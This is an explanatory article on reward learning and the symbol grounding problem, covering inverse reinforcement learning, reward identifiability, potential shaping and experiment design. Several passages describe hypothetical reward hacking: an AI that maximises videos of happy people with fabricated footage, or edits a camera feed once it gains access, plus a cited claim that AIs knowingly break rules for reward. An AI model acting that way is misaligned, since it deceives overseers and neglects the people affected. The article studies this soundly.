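# Symbol grounding and reward functions: can the intended reward be picked out from data alone?

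## What does it mean to ground a reward function?

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation an artificial agent can encounter. The agent chooses its actions to make those numbers large over time, so the rule in effect sets its goal. For a board game, an engineer can write the rule by hand because winning is easy to define. Nobody knows how to write one for "make people happy", so designers who want such a goal usually use reward learning, in which the machine infers the rule from data such as human demonstrations, comparisons between two answers, or labelled examples.

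Many rules usually fit the same data. A machine that learns from videos of happy people could end up with either happy people or videos of happy people as its goal, because every video in the collection fits both. This is a form of the symbol grounding problem, an older question in cognitive science and philosophy about what connects a symbol to the thing it stands for. Grounding a reward function means linking the quantity a machine maximises to what its designers had in mind, in a way that holds even in situations the data never covered.

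### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) gave the problem its standard form. Stevan Harnad, a psychologist then at Princeton, was arguing against the view that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rule. A symbol system in this sense has tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as marks on paper or events in a computer, and explicit rules for combining them based only on their shapes. A reader can also interpret the whole system as being about something. Harnad's objection is that this interpretation comes from the reader and not from the manipulation of the tokens.

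Suppose someone has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains characters that mean nothing to the learner using more characters that mean nothing to the learner, and never connects them to things in the world. Harnad considers this difficult but possible, since people who crack codes and ancient scripts do something very similar. They can do it because they already have a first language and experience of the world, and can guess what an ancient scribe or an enemy government would write about. Harnad thinks the task is impossible for a learner who has no first language and must get one from the dictionary. On this view, replacing the dictionary with the whole of Chinese literature would not help, because it would only provide more symbols.

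The argument resembles John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes the two. Searle asks whether such a system understands anything, while Harnad asks how its internal symbols could be about anything, regardless of whether it understands. Harnad's narrower question is enough for reward functions, because a machine can steer the world towards the wrong outcome whether or not it understands what it is doing.

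Harnad's remedy begins with the senses. A horse casts a pattern on the retina, and an internal copy of that pattern lets a creature compare one horse with another. To identify horses, the creature needs a feature detector, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from things it could mistake for them. The name "horse" attaches to the detector's output. New names can then be formed by combining existing ones. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra at first sight.

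Harnad suggests using a neural network to find the features. The network would learn them from feedback on the confusable alternatives it has encountered so far, so its solution would be provisional. A network that has learned to tell horses from cows has not had to tell horses from photographs of horses. Harnad accepts that provisional features fail, and borrows an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. People might attach the word "gold" to a shiny yellow metal and later discover fool's gold, which looks the same. Their old features would no longer be enough to identify gold, but "gold" would still be the right word for what they had been trying to pick out, and they would look for better features. They could do so only because they had new information and cared which metal they had.

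In a note, Harnad confined the problem to models of the mind. If a symbol system performs as well as its engineers want, they have no reason to require that its symbols mean anything in themselves, though grounding might help somewhat in robotics and machine vision.

### An encyclopaedia that nobody can read

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, emphasizes performance instead, and treats grounding as a practical problem for a learning algorithm to solve, at least roughly. A detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, an undeciphered script from Bronze Age Crete, would contain an enormous amount of information in the information-theoretic sense, but a modern reader could do almost nothing with it. A short text in both Linear A and English, like the Rosetta Stone, would contain far less information, yet it would let the reader translate the whole encyclopaedia.

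Armstrong explains that the encyclopaedia's author knew the world and used symbols with a stable link to it. Readers lost the link when the language died, and the short text restores it. If a random process had produced a book of the same length, any key that turned it into a description of the world would have to be huge, because the key would have to contain the description.

Real scholars of Linear A are in roughly this position, but without the bilingual text. According to AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), the script shares 60 syllable signs with Linear B, which Michael Ventris deciphered in 1952 and identified as Greek. Scholars can therefore guess the sound of much of an inscription without knowing what it meant. Adkins (2026), in *Cracking the code*, adds that the language has no confirmed relative and that only about 7,500 characters survive, so few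 that almost any hypothesis will have scattered matches. Tom Di Mino, the AI engineer in the headline, reads the script as an extinct Semitic language, and outsiders have no independent text to check his reading against.

Patterns within a text give some evidence about meaning, and Armstrong is less strict than Harnad on this point. Suppose a reader meets two unknown words, "gavagai" and "snark", and suspects that "gavagai" means either rabbit or cooked meal and that "snark" means fur. If "snark" nearly always accompanies "gavagai", rabbit becomes the better guess; if it never does, cooked meal becomes the better guess. This inference works only for a reader like Harnad's second-language learner, who already has rabbits, meals and fur among the possible meanings.

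Even then, some interpretations fit the evidence equally well. A speaker who has only ever seen white rabbits might use "gavagai" to mean white rabbits, or to mean rabbits while believing that all rabbits are white. The speaker would behave the same way under either interpretation until a brown rabbit appeared.

Armstrong also gives a test for grounding that one agent can apply to another. Let $f_A$ be some feature in the mind of agent A, such as A's count of the people in a room, and let $f_B$ be agent B's own feature for the same thing. B regards A's feature as perfectly grounded if, for every history of observations $h$ that B might have and every value $n$,

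$$P_B(f_A = n \mid h) = P_B(f_B = n \mid h).$$

In words, B always expects A's count to match B's own best estimate. Armstrong thinks this condition is far too strong for ordinary use. B should trust A's count when A is in the room and B is outside, but not when their positions are reversed. Even in the room, A could mistake a convincing humanoid robot for a person in bad light. We therefore have to find out empirically where A's symbols track the world and where they don't. The worry for a reward function is that a capable agent may reach situations where the symbols no longer track the world.

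### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. At each step the agent is in a *state*, written $s$, and takes an *action*, $a$. The action leads to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*, which the reward function $R(s,a)$ determines. A *policy*, $\pi$, is a rule for what to do in each state. The agent's task is to find a policy that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

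$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

Here $t$ is the step number, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over what may happen when the agent follows $\pi$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When the reward depends only on the state, we can write it as $R(s)$.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the exchange with an agent that learns it is in state 65, chooses action 2 and receives 7 units of reward. A designer may know that state 65 is a kitchen with a clean floor, but the agent has only the numbers, much like the reader of the Chinese dictionary, who has only the symbols.

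Reward learning infers $R$ from data. When the data are labelled examples, the learner looks for a function whose scores match the labels. In inverse reinforcement learning, the data are an agent's behaviour, and the learner looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would have been the best choice. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a common setup in which a neural network learns to predict how a human would rate a piece of behaviour, and its predictions then serve as rewards for training a policy.

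### Happy humans, or videos of happy humans

In an example from Armstrong, designers train an AI on videos of happy humans. They want it to learn the reward function $R_1$, which rewards more happy humans, but it could instead learn $R_2$, which rewards more videos of happy humans.

To see why the training data cannot separate the two reward functions, split each state into the scene $x$ in front of the camera and the resulting video $v$. Let $R_1$ be 1 if the scene contains a happy human and 0 otherwise, and let $R_2$ be 1 if the video shows a happy human and 0 otherwise. The designers collect footage that accurately shows the scene, with happy people in some videos but not others, and label it correctly.

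| Situation | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happy person on camera | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| An unhappy person on camera | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| A happy person with no camera near | 1 | 0 | No |
| A fabricated video of a happy person who does not exist | 0 | 1 | No |

In honest footage the video shows a happy human exactly when the scene contains one. So for every training example $s_i$ with label $\ell_i$,

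$$R_1(s_i) = R_2(s_i) = \ell_i.$$

A million more honest videos would only add rows of the top two kinds. But an agent with the power to act would behave very differently depending on which function it maximized. Under $R_2$, a warehouse of hard drives full of synthetic smiles earns a very high reward, regardless of what happens to the people outside it.

$R_1$ is the *intended reward*, the one the designers meant. $R_2$ is a *signal reward*, which scores a sign or measurement of a thing instead of the thing itself. The designers could rule out $R_2$ by adding fabricated videos to the data and labelling them 0. But a function that rewards genuine recordings of happy people would still fit the data, and an agent that maximised it would have reason to keep people happy mainly in front of cameras. Each new kind of example rules out some unintended reward functions and leaves others. The example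 also assumes that "happy" is a yes-or-no property that a labeller can read off a face, which Armstrong admits is a massive simplification.

### Compatible rewards and extra specification

Both $R_1$ and $R_2$ are *compatible rewards*, meaning reward functions that would have produced exactly the data observed, whether those data are labels or behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the argument for the case of inverse reinforcement learning: if two reward functions lead to the same best policy, and so to the same distribution of recorded behaviour, then no estimation method that uses only the recordings can tell them apart, however much data there is.

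Probability theory leads to the same place. Let $D$ be the data. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two rewards after seeing $D$ are

$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid D)}{P(R_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid R_1)}{P(D \mid R_2)} \times \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}.$$

When both rewards predict the data equally well, the middle fraction equals 1 and the odds do not change. A learner that ends up favouring $R_1$ must have favoured it from the start or received something besides $D$.

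*Extra specification* is anything beyond the original reward data that favours one compatible reward over another. It can be a prior, an assumption, a further label or an answer from a person. Armstrong's bilingual text is extra specification for the encyclopaedia. In decipherment, too, such help can take the place of data. Cao, a Google research engineer who worked on the machine decipherment of Linear B, told Communications of the ACM that the stronger the prior knowledge in an algorithm, the less data it needs. For Linear B, the researchers already knew that the language and Greek have many related words.

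Reward learning has used extra specification from the start, though it is often described as technique. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed in 2000 to choose among rewards by a maximum-margin rule, which requires the expert's behaviour to beat every alternative by a fixed margin. This rule does not come from the demonstrations. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the problem ill-posed without further assumptions and adds priors on sparsity and rank, which amount to assuming that the true reward has a simple structure.

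Such a rule can pick out a single answer that is wrong. A recent dispute about the Indus script, another undeciphered writing system, shows how easily this can happen. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) reports that Siva Raj, a data scientist working with the AI assistant Claude, tested Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda against the inscriptions on Indus seals and concluded that Tamil fitted best. As a control, Raj's team scrambled the signs and tried again. Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, then ran Japanese through the same code and could "read" one of the same seals in Japanese. Raj's procedure picked one of three candidates, but its assumptions about how seals work were loose enough to also allow Japanese, which almost nobody believes is the language of the script.

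### Concept, candidate and conduct

People who ask whether an AI's reward is grounded may be asking any of three questions, and the answers can differ for the same system.

One question is whether the system has the intended concept at all, meaning that something inside it tracks happy humans as distinct from footage of them. Of the three questions, this is the closest to Harnad's problem. A learner that has only seen honest videos may never have needed to distinguish the two. A system with wider experience may well do so, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models already have internal states with the right kind of link to the world.

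Another question is whether the candidate rewards include one built on that concept. Reward learning searches some range of functions, and $R_1$ may lie outside it. Suppose the reward model takes only the pixels of the video as input. A real happy person and a perfect fabrication then produce the same input, so the model must score them the same, and no setting of its parameters makes it equal to $R_1$. The same machine might have an excellent model of human beings in another component that the reward model doesn't use. Armstrong's suggestion that an AI could hedge between $R_1$ and $R_2$ also assumes that $R_1$ is among the candidates.

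The remaining question is whether the system acts on that reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, follows the usual convention that the reward signal defines the agent's goal, which correctly describes the task that designers set. But training searches for a policy whose behaviour scores well, and the resulting policy need not contain the reward function used to score it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning rewards an AI for what it does, but why it does so remains largely unknown. It also points to evidence of AIs that, in pursuit of reward, knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them. Such a system understands the rule well enough to recognise a breach, but something else guides its behaviour.

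## How many reward functions fit the behaviour of a rational agent?

Infinitely many reward functions fit an agent's behaviour even under the best possible conditions for inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent never makes a mistake and the learner knows exactly how the environment works and has unlimited recordings. One of these functions assigns zero reward to everything. Every policy is optimal for it, including the one in the recordings, because all policies earn the same reward.

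Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the paper that introduced the field. They also worked out exactly which rewards fit. For each state, compare what the agent can expect if it takes its usual action with what it can expect if it tries some other action once and then goes back to its usual policy. A reward is compatible if the usual action never comes out worse. In symbols, for every action $a$,

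$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, $P_a$ contains the probabilities of moving between states under action $a$, and $P_\pi$ contains the same probabilities under the observed policy. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the expected total reward from each state. All these conditions are linear, so the compatible rewards fill a region of the space of reward functions, and this region always includes the zero reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, calls solutions like the zero reward "just silly". A learner can exclude the zero reward by assuming that the agent wants something, but the other rewards in the region remain possible.

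### Which differences between rewards matter

Not all of this ambiguity is harmful. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to tell when it is. The paper treats a data source as a function $f$, where $f(R)$ is all the data that a person or agent with reward function $R$ would produce if collection never stopped, such as an expert's complete behaviour or a person's ranking of every pair of recordings. If $R^*$ is the true reward, then $R$ is compatible with the data exactly when $f(R) = f(R^*)$. When more than one reward function is compatible, the true reward is *partially identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data narrow it down only to a set of reward functions.

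Now let $g(R)$ be whatever the designers want to compute from the reward, such as the best policy for a robot in a particular building. The ambiguity is harmless for that purpose if, for all rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$,

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

Some ambiguity in the reward function is harmless for almost any purpose. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that gets rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 from four states makes the same choices as one that gets 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Changing the units from dollars to cents gives an agent no reason to act differently, and neither does adding a fixed bonus to every step of a task that never ends.

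Whether other ambiguity does harm depends on how the reward function is used. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a Google Maps project that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The recommendations cover much the same roads as the recorded trips, so two reward functions that match on those roads would serve about equally well. The survey also describes economists who wanted to predict what car buyers in Denmark would do if the country's tax on new cars, long one of the highest in the world, were cut. Past tax rates had varied too little to show this, so the economists needed to know the buyers' preferences. Two reward functions can explain every purchase under the old tax and still give different predictions for a lower one. The same problem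 arises when an AI gains new abilities, because reward functions that fit the earlier data equally well can differ on the options it now has.

### A prize for arriving or a wage for staying

Demonstrations cannot separate rewards that belong to one particularly large family. Ng and colleagues described it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), which asks how engineers can alter a reward without changing the best policy. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Then turn the original reward, $R_1$, into a new one, $R_2$, by adding to each step's reward the amount

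$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. On each step the agent collects the potential of the state it reaches, discounted by one step, and gives up the potential of the state it leaves. This change is called *potential shaping*.

Suppose a world has two states, A and B, and the agent can stay or move at each step. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let $R_1$ give a reward of 1 for each step that ends in B. Let $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = 10$.

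| Step | $R_1$ | $0.9\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ | $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| B to B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | −10 |

$R_1$ looks like the reward of someone who enjoys living in B. $R_2$ looks like the reward of someone who wins a large prize for entering B, gets nothing from being there, and pays a large fine for leaving. Yet the best policy under both is to go to B and stay. Starting from A, this earns $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ under $R_1$ and a single reward of 10 under $R_2$. Starting from B, staying beats a trip to A and back by 1 under both reward functions (10 to 9 under $R_1$, and 0 to −1 under $R_2$).

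The margins match because almost all of the shaping cancels out. Whatever potential the agent collects on arriving in a state, it gives back on the next step, so over a whole run

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent cannot change that state. Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any change to the reward other than shaping or multiplication by a positive number may alter the best policy, unless we assume more about the environment.

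A potential of 10 in both states subtracts 1 from every step, so the agent gets 0 for steps that end in B and −1 for steps that end in A. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) give an everyday example of this ambiguity, in which someone who moves from A to B may like B or may dislike A.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) works out the size of the family for a noisily rational agent. Such an agent sometimes chooses every action, but chooses better actions more often, according to a known formula. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward on state-action pairs consists of $nk$ numbers. Behaviour in each state reveals $k-1$ independent proportions, so $n(k-1)$ are known in total and $n$ numbers remain free, however long the agent is observed. In the world of A and B there are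 four rewards and two observed proportions, and the two free numbers correspond to $\Phi(A)$ and $\Phi(B)$.

Cao and colleagues proved that every choice of those numbers gives exactly one compatible reward:

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the amount of noise, $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and $v(s)$ is the value to the agent of being in state $s$. Behaviour shows how much the agent favours one action over another, but not how much of that preference comes from immediate reward and how much from better prospects later.

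Setting $v$ to zero everywhere leaves a strange reward that still fits the behaviour, $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is higher for actions the agent takes more often. According to Cao and colleagues, many methods of inverse reinforcement learning come close to choosing this reward because they tacitly assume that the demonstrator does not look ahead. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) choose it deliberately in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so this reward can replace the true one when calculating the difference in value between any two policies in the environment where the data came from. It would be useless as a goal for an AI in unfamiliar surroundings, because it specifies nothing for situations in which nobody has acted.

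Because so many rewards are equivalent, comparing two of them number by number is misleading. *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Gleave, 2022) introduces a distance called EPIC that compares classes of equivalent rewards instead. Rewards that are close by this measure lead to policies with similar returns, even when the environment's dynamics change. But measuring how far a learned reward is from the intended one requires already having the intended one, so EPIC is useful mainly for testing learning methods on tasks where the intended reward is known.

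### Rewards for things that could not happen

When an action can lead to several outcomes, behaviour reveals even less. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the rewards for reaching them are 4 and 6. Changing those rewards to 0 and 10 leaves the average at 5, and an agent that maximises its expected total has no reason to act differently. Skalse and colleagues call this change *S′-redistribution*. It covers every change from $R_1$ to $R_2$ that satisfies

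$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(s,a)}\left[R_1(s,a,s')\right] = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(s,a)}\left[R_2(s,a,s')\right]$$

for every state and action.

Outcomes with probability zero do not enter this average, so the equation holds whether the reward for an impossible transition is −5 or 5 million. No kind of behaviour and no comparison that Skalse and colleagues analysed constrains these rewards.

Suppose the AI that learned from videos of happy people now works in a house where a camera feed shows the living room. During training the AI cannot alter the feed, so an unhappy person always looks unhappy on the screen. The transition from "unhappy person, accurate feed" to "unhappy person, feed showing a smile" therefore has probability zero. One compatible reward function assigns 0 to that transition and another assigns 1,000, and both fit every recording perfectly.

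Then a software update gives the AI access to the video files, which makes the transition possible without changing either reward function. The ambiguity was harmless while the transition was impossible, but now the best policy depends on a number that the training data never constrained. With the first value the AI has no reason to edit the feed, while with the second it should edit the feed at every opportunity.

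Skalse and colleagues observe that when the states an AI can reach in deployment differ greatly from those in training, the learned reward depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some functions over others. If the designers are lucky, that tendency favours the reward they intended.

If an optimal expert could have reached a state but never did, that state's reward could still take many values, but none high enough to have made going there worthwhile. So a demonstrator who can edit the feed but leaves it alone provides some evidence about the reward for editing, while one with no access to the feed provides none. Designers who lock down the training environment for safety also remove this evidence.

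The trouble doesn't even require a new ability. Skalse and colleagues proved that a small change in the odds can be enough. Suppose that a certain joke leaves its listener happy 90 per cent of the time in training, but only 80 per cent of the time in deployment, where the audience is a little tougher. The intended reward is 1 for a happy listener and 0 for an unhappy one. Compare it with a reward of 101.8 for a happy listener and −907.2 for an unhappy one:

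$$0.9 \times 101.8 + 0.1 \times (-907.2) = 0.9,$$
$$0.8 \times 101.8 + 0.2 \times (-907.2) = -100.$$

In training, the two rewards have the same average, 0.9, so no one can distinguish them by observing behaviour. In deployment, the intended reward averages 0.8 and the other averages −100, so an AI that maximised the other would stop telling jokes. Other pairs of numbers can produce any deployment average. If the odds for an action differ at all between training and deployment, then for any value, some compatible reward gives the action that value in deployment.

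This result depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome, $s'$. If designers allow only rewards of the form $R(s,a)$, reward can't be redistributed among outcomes, but then the reward for telling the joke is the same whether or not anybody laughs. Designers could instead use rewards that depend on the state alone, as in the table of happy people and videos. But then the data don't determine the reward of any state that the agent never reached in training, such as a house with a doctored feed. Restricting the form of the reward is also extra specification, since the recordings don't determine which form is right.

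### Why a perfect demonstrator reveals so little

Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions several common kinds of data can't rule out. A *trajectory* is a full record of states and actions, and a *fragment* is a piece of one. All the entries below assume unlimited data.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| The best actions in every state | Any change that keeps exactly the same actions best in that environment |
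| The choices of a noisily rational agent in every state | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Recordings of a noisily rational agent | The same, and rewards for transitions that the agent can't reach |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and rewards for unreachable transitions |
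| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions, the scale of the reward and, in some environments, everything except the order and sign of the rewards |

A perfect agent reveals less about its reward function than an agent that makes mistakes of a known kind. In the world of A and B, a perfect agent never leaves B, whether the fine for leaving is 10 or 10,000. A noisy agent sometimes leaves, and how often it does so indicates the size of the fine.

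The same thing happens when people compare recordings. In the usual model, a person who compares two fragments with total rewards $G_1$ and $G_2$ prefers the second with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta G_2}}{e^{\beta G_1} + e^{\beta G_2}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With $\beta = 1$, a person chooses a fragment worth 3 over a fragment worth 2 about 73 per cent of the time. If the gap were 10 instead of 1, the figure would be above 99.99 per cent. An error-free judge would choose the better fragment every time in both cases, and the learner would find out only which one is better.

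Knowing only the order of the outcomes can lead to the wrong policy when chance is involved. Suppose an agent chooses once between a guaranteed reward of 2 and a coin flip between 1 and 4. The coin flip is better, with an average of 2.5. If the guaranteed reward rises to 3, it becomes the better choice, but an error-free judge would still rank the three outcomes in the same order. Error-free comparisons therefore can't always identify an optimal policy, but most of the other sources, including noisy comparisons and recordings of optimal or noisily rational agents, contain enough information to find one in the environment that supplied the data.

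Comparisons of fragments can also resolve the ambiguity left by potential shaping. If a judge compares a clip of an agent entering B with a clip of an agent staying there, the judge's choices show which reward is right, because the two clips are worth the same under $R_1$ but entering is worth 10 more under $R_2$. Comparing whole trajectories that all start in A would not help, because each has the same total under $R_1$ as under $R_2$.

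These results rest on strong assumptions. The advantage of noisy comparisons disappears if people's mistakes follow a different formula from the one assumed, and people's choices seldom match the models that learning algorithms use. Even if the model is exactly right, the comparisons cover only things that can happen. Designers could add an invented clip of a doctored feed, but they would have to think of that possibility beforehand.

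### Watching the same agent somewhere else

If several reward functions fit an agent's behaviour in one environment, watching it in another can help narrow them down. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that always takes a shortest path through a maze to a square called $x$. It may care only about $x$, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square called $y$ and choose a shortest path through $y$ when there is one. Moving the walls can reveal which is true. In one of their rearranged mazes, the agent heads for $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4, which also gives some idea of how much it values each.

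Amin and Singh call ambiguity *experimental* if further experiments can remove it and *representational* if they can't. Representational ambiguity includes the choice of units, the constant bonus and the zero reward. No experiment can rule out the zero reward, because it is consistent with whatever the agent does.

They then ask how quickly an all-powerful experimenter, who could arrange any transitions among a fixed list of states, could remove the experimental part. The experimenter first pairs up the states. One action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the partner state, so its choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. The better states go on to the next round. With 1,000 states, ten rounds are enough to find the best state, and another ten to find the worst. Next, in each remaining state, the agent can either stay for ever or take a gamble that leads permanently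 to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. The experimenter adjusts $\alpha$ to find the point at which the agent's choice switches, which shows where the state's reward lies between the two extremes. Seven adjustments, made for all the states at once, fix each reward to within 1% of the difference between the worst and best rewards. So about 27 well-chosen environments are enough for 1,000 states. In general, the number grows only with the logarithm of $d/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error.

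Real experimenters have less power, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who can only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square gave the agent a reward of 10, five gave 1, and the rest gave 0. With a single maze, the error on the worst-judged square was more than 5, even for the best combination of maze and settings they tried. An algorithm that chose each new maze to rule out as many remaining reward functions as possible reduced this error to 0.27 after 25 mazes. Choosing mazes at random reduced it only to 0.97.

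Cao and colleagues proved that a noisily rational agent's behaviour in two suitable environments determines its reward up to a constant, provided that the reward is the same in both. The environments can differ in their transitions, or the agent can be more patient in one than in the other.

Observing an agent at different discount factors helps identify its reward because potential shaping cancels out only at the discount factor used to construct it. In the world of A and B, shaping $R_1$ with $\Phi(A) = 0$, $\Phi(B) = -20$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ gives a new reward of −17 for entering B, 3 for each step spent there, and 20 for leaving. At a discount factor of 0.9, staying in B gives a discounted total of 30, while leaving and returning at once gives 29, so the best policy is still to stay. At 0.5, staying gives only 6, while leaving for good gives 20. An agent with $R_1$ would stay in B at either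 discount factor, so observing the same agent at 0.5 rules out one of the two rewards.

A little algebra extends this to every potential in the two-state world. Suppose two rewards both explain a noisy agent's behaviour at discounts $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$. Their difference must then be a shaping term at both discounts, so there are potentials $\Phi$ and $\tilde\Phi$ with

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \tilde\gamma\tilde\Phi(s') - \tilde\Phi(s)$$

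for every step from $s$ to $s'$. Let $D = \Phi(B) - \Phi(A)$, and define $\tilde D$ in the same way. Comparing steps with different starting points gives $D = \tilde D$, and comparing steps with different end points gives $\gamma D = \tilde\gamma \tilde D$. If the discounts differ, both equations can hold only when $D = 0$. The potential is then the same in both states, and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

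*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same question for two and three experts, including experts who share an environment and differ only in their discount factor.

Two nearly identical environments satisfy the theorem but are of little practical use because, as Cao and colleagues note, small errors in estimating behaviour can become large errors in the reward. In the two-state example, the calculation divides by $\gamma - \tilde\gamma$, so with discounts of 0.90 and 0.91 an error can grow about a hundredfold.

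Observing an agent as it approaches a deadline can substitute for observing it in a second environment. With one step left and no reward at the end, the agent's choice depends only on the immediate reward. If $\lambda = 1$, a noisy agent with $R_1$ chooses B on that step about 73 per cent of the time, and one with $R_2$ chooses it almost always. Building on work by Kim and others, Cao and colleagues gave conditions under which such observations determine the agent's reward up to a constant. The learner must know what reward the agent gets at the end, and the reward function must not change over time.

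These methods succeed by adding new observations to the original recordings and assuming that the agent wants the same thing in every environment. The learner also has to know the discount factor, which van der Laan and colleagues treat as given because choices alone don't reveal it. All of this is extra specification, but designers can gather much of it by experiment. To settle the reward for editing the feed, they would have to put a demonstrator in a house where editing is possible and watch what happens. Even Amin and Singh's all-powerful experimenter works from a fixed list of states, and someone must first include the doctored feed in that list.

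### Choosing one reward from the set

When more environments aren't available, researchers often add a rule that selects one reward, as economists have long done. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that a standard economic model of repeated choice is mathematically the same as the model of a noisily rational agent. In the economists' version, the agent always takes the best option, but which option is best depends partly on passing tastes that the researcher cannot see. In the machine learning version, the agent places some value on being unpredictable. Both produce exactly the same data, so no one can tell from behaviour which description is true.

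Economists usually choose a reference action, or anchor, and fix its reward in every state, typically at zero. This determines the $n$ free numbers and leaves a single compatible reward function, but which one depends on the anchor. In the world of A and B, if heading for A always has reward zero, the only compatible reward function is $R_1$, which gives 1 for ending in B, and the agent appears to like B. If heading for B always has reward zero instead, the only compatible reward function gives −1 for ending in A, and the agent appears to dislike A. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the rule by fixing the average reward under a reference policy, which again yields one reward function for each choice of reference.

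In the original environment, the choice of anchor doesn't affect the best policy. But suppose the agent is locked in A and has a button that ends the task with a reward of zero. An agent that likes B gets nothing whether or not it presses the button. An agent that dislikes A expects to lose 10 in total by staying, so it presses the button. With the button available, the choice of anchor is a claim about what the agent wants, and that claim may be false. Sometimes there are good grounds for the claim. For example, van der Laan and colleagues mention an outside option that one can reasonably assume brings no immediate reward. But that assumption comes from knowledge of the situation, not from the recorded choices, so an anchor is extra specification whenever the learned reward has to work in a new environment. Fixing only the units, or adding a constant in a task that never ends, is not extra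 specification, because no decision depends on it.

Shehab and colleagues apply their sparsity and rank priors to rewards that can change over time, where the ambiguity is worse because each time step adds its own free parameters. The sparsity prior is that the reward changes as seldom as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the final step, extending each stretch of behaviour until a single unchanging reward can no longer explain it, then records a change and starts a new stretch. They prove that this procedure efficiently finds the smallest possible number of changes. The rank prior is that the reward at every time step combines the same few features, and they look for the smallest number of features that fits the behaviour.

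Shehab and colleagues use Occam's razor to justify preferring few changes in the reward, but this preference, like any extra specification, can mislead. Suppose a commuter wants quiet on some mornings and company on others, but one constant reward explains every route the commuter took. The algorithm will select the constant reward even though the commuter's wishes changed.

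## Can a preference for simplicity find the reward of an imperfect agent?

The methods in the previous section all depend on knowing how an agent's choices follow from its reward, either because the agent chooses perfectly or because its mistakes follow a known formula. Neither is true of people. They procrastinate, forget things, and offer more for a box of chocolates if they have just heard a large number, and random noise doesn't explain the patterns in these mistakes. A learner therefore has to infer a person's reward and their habits of error together, from the same behaviour.

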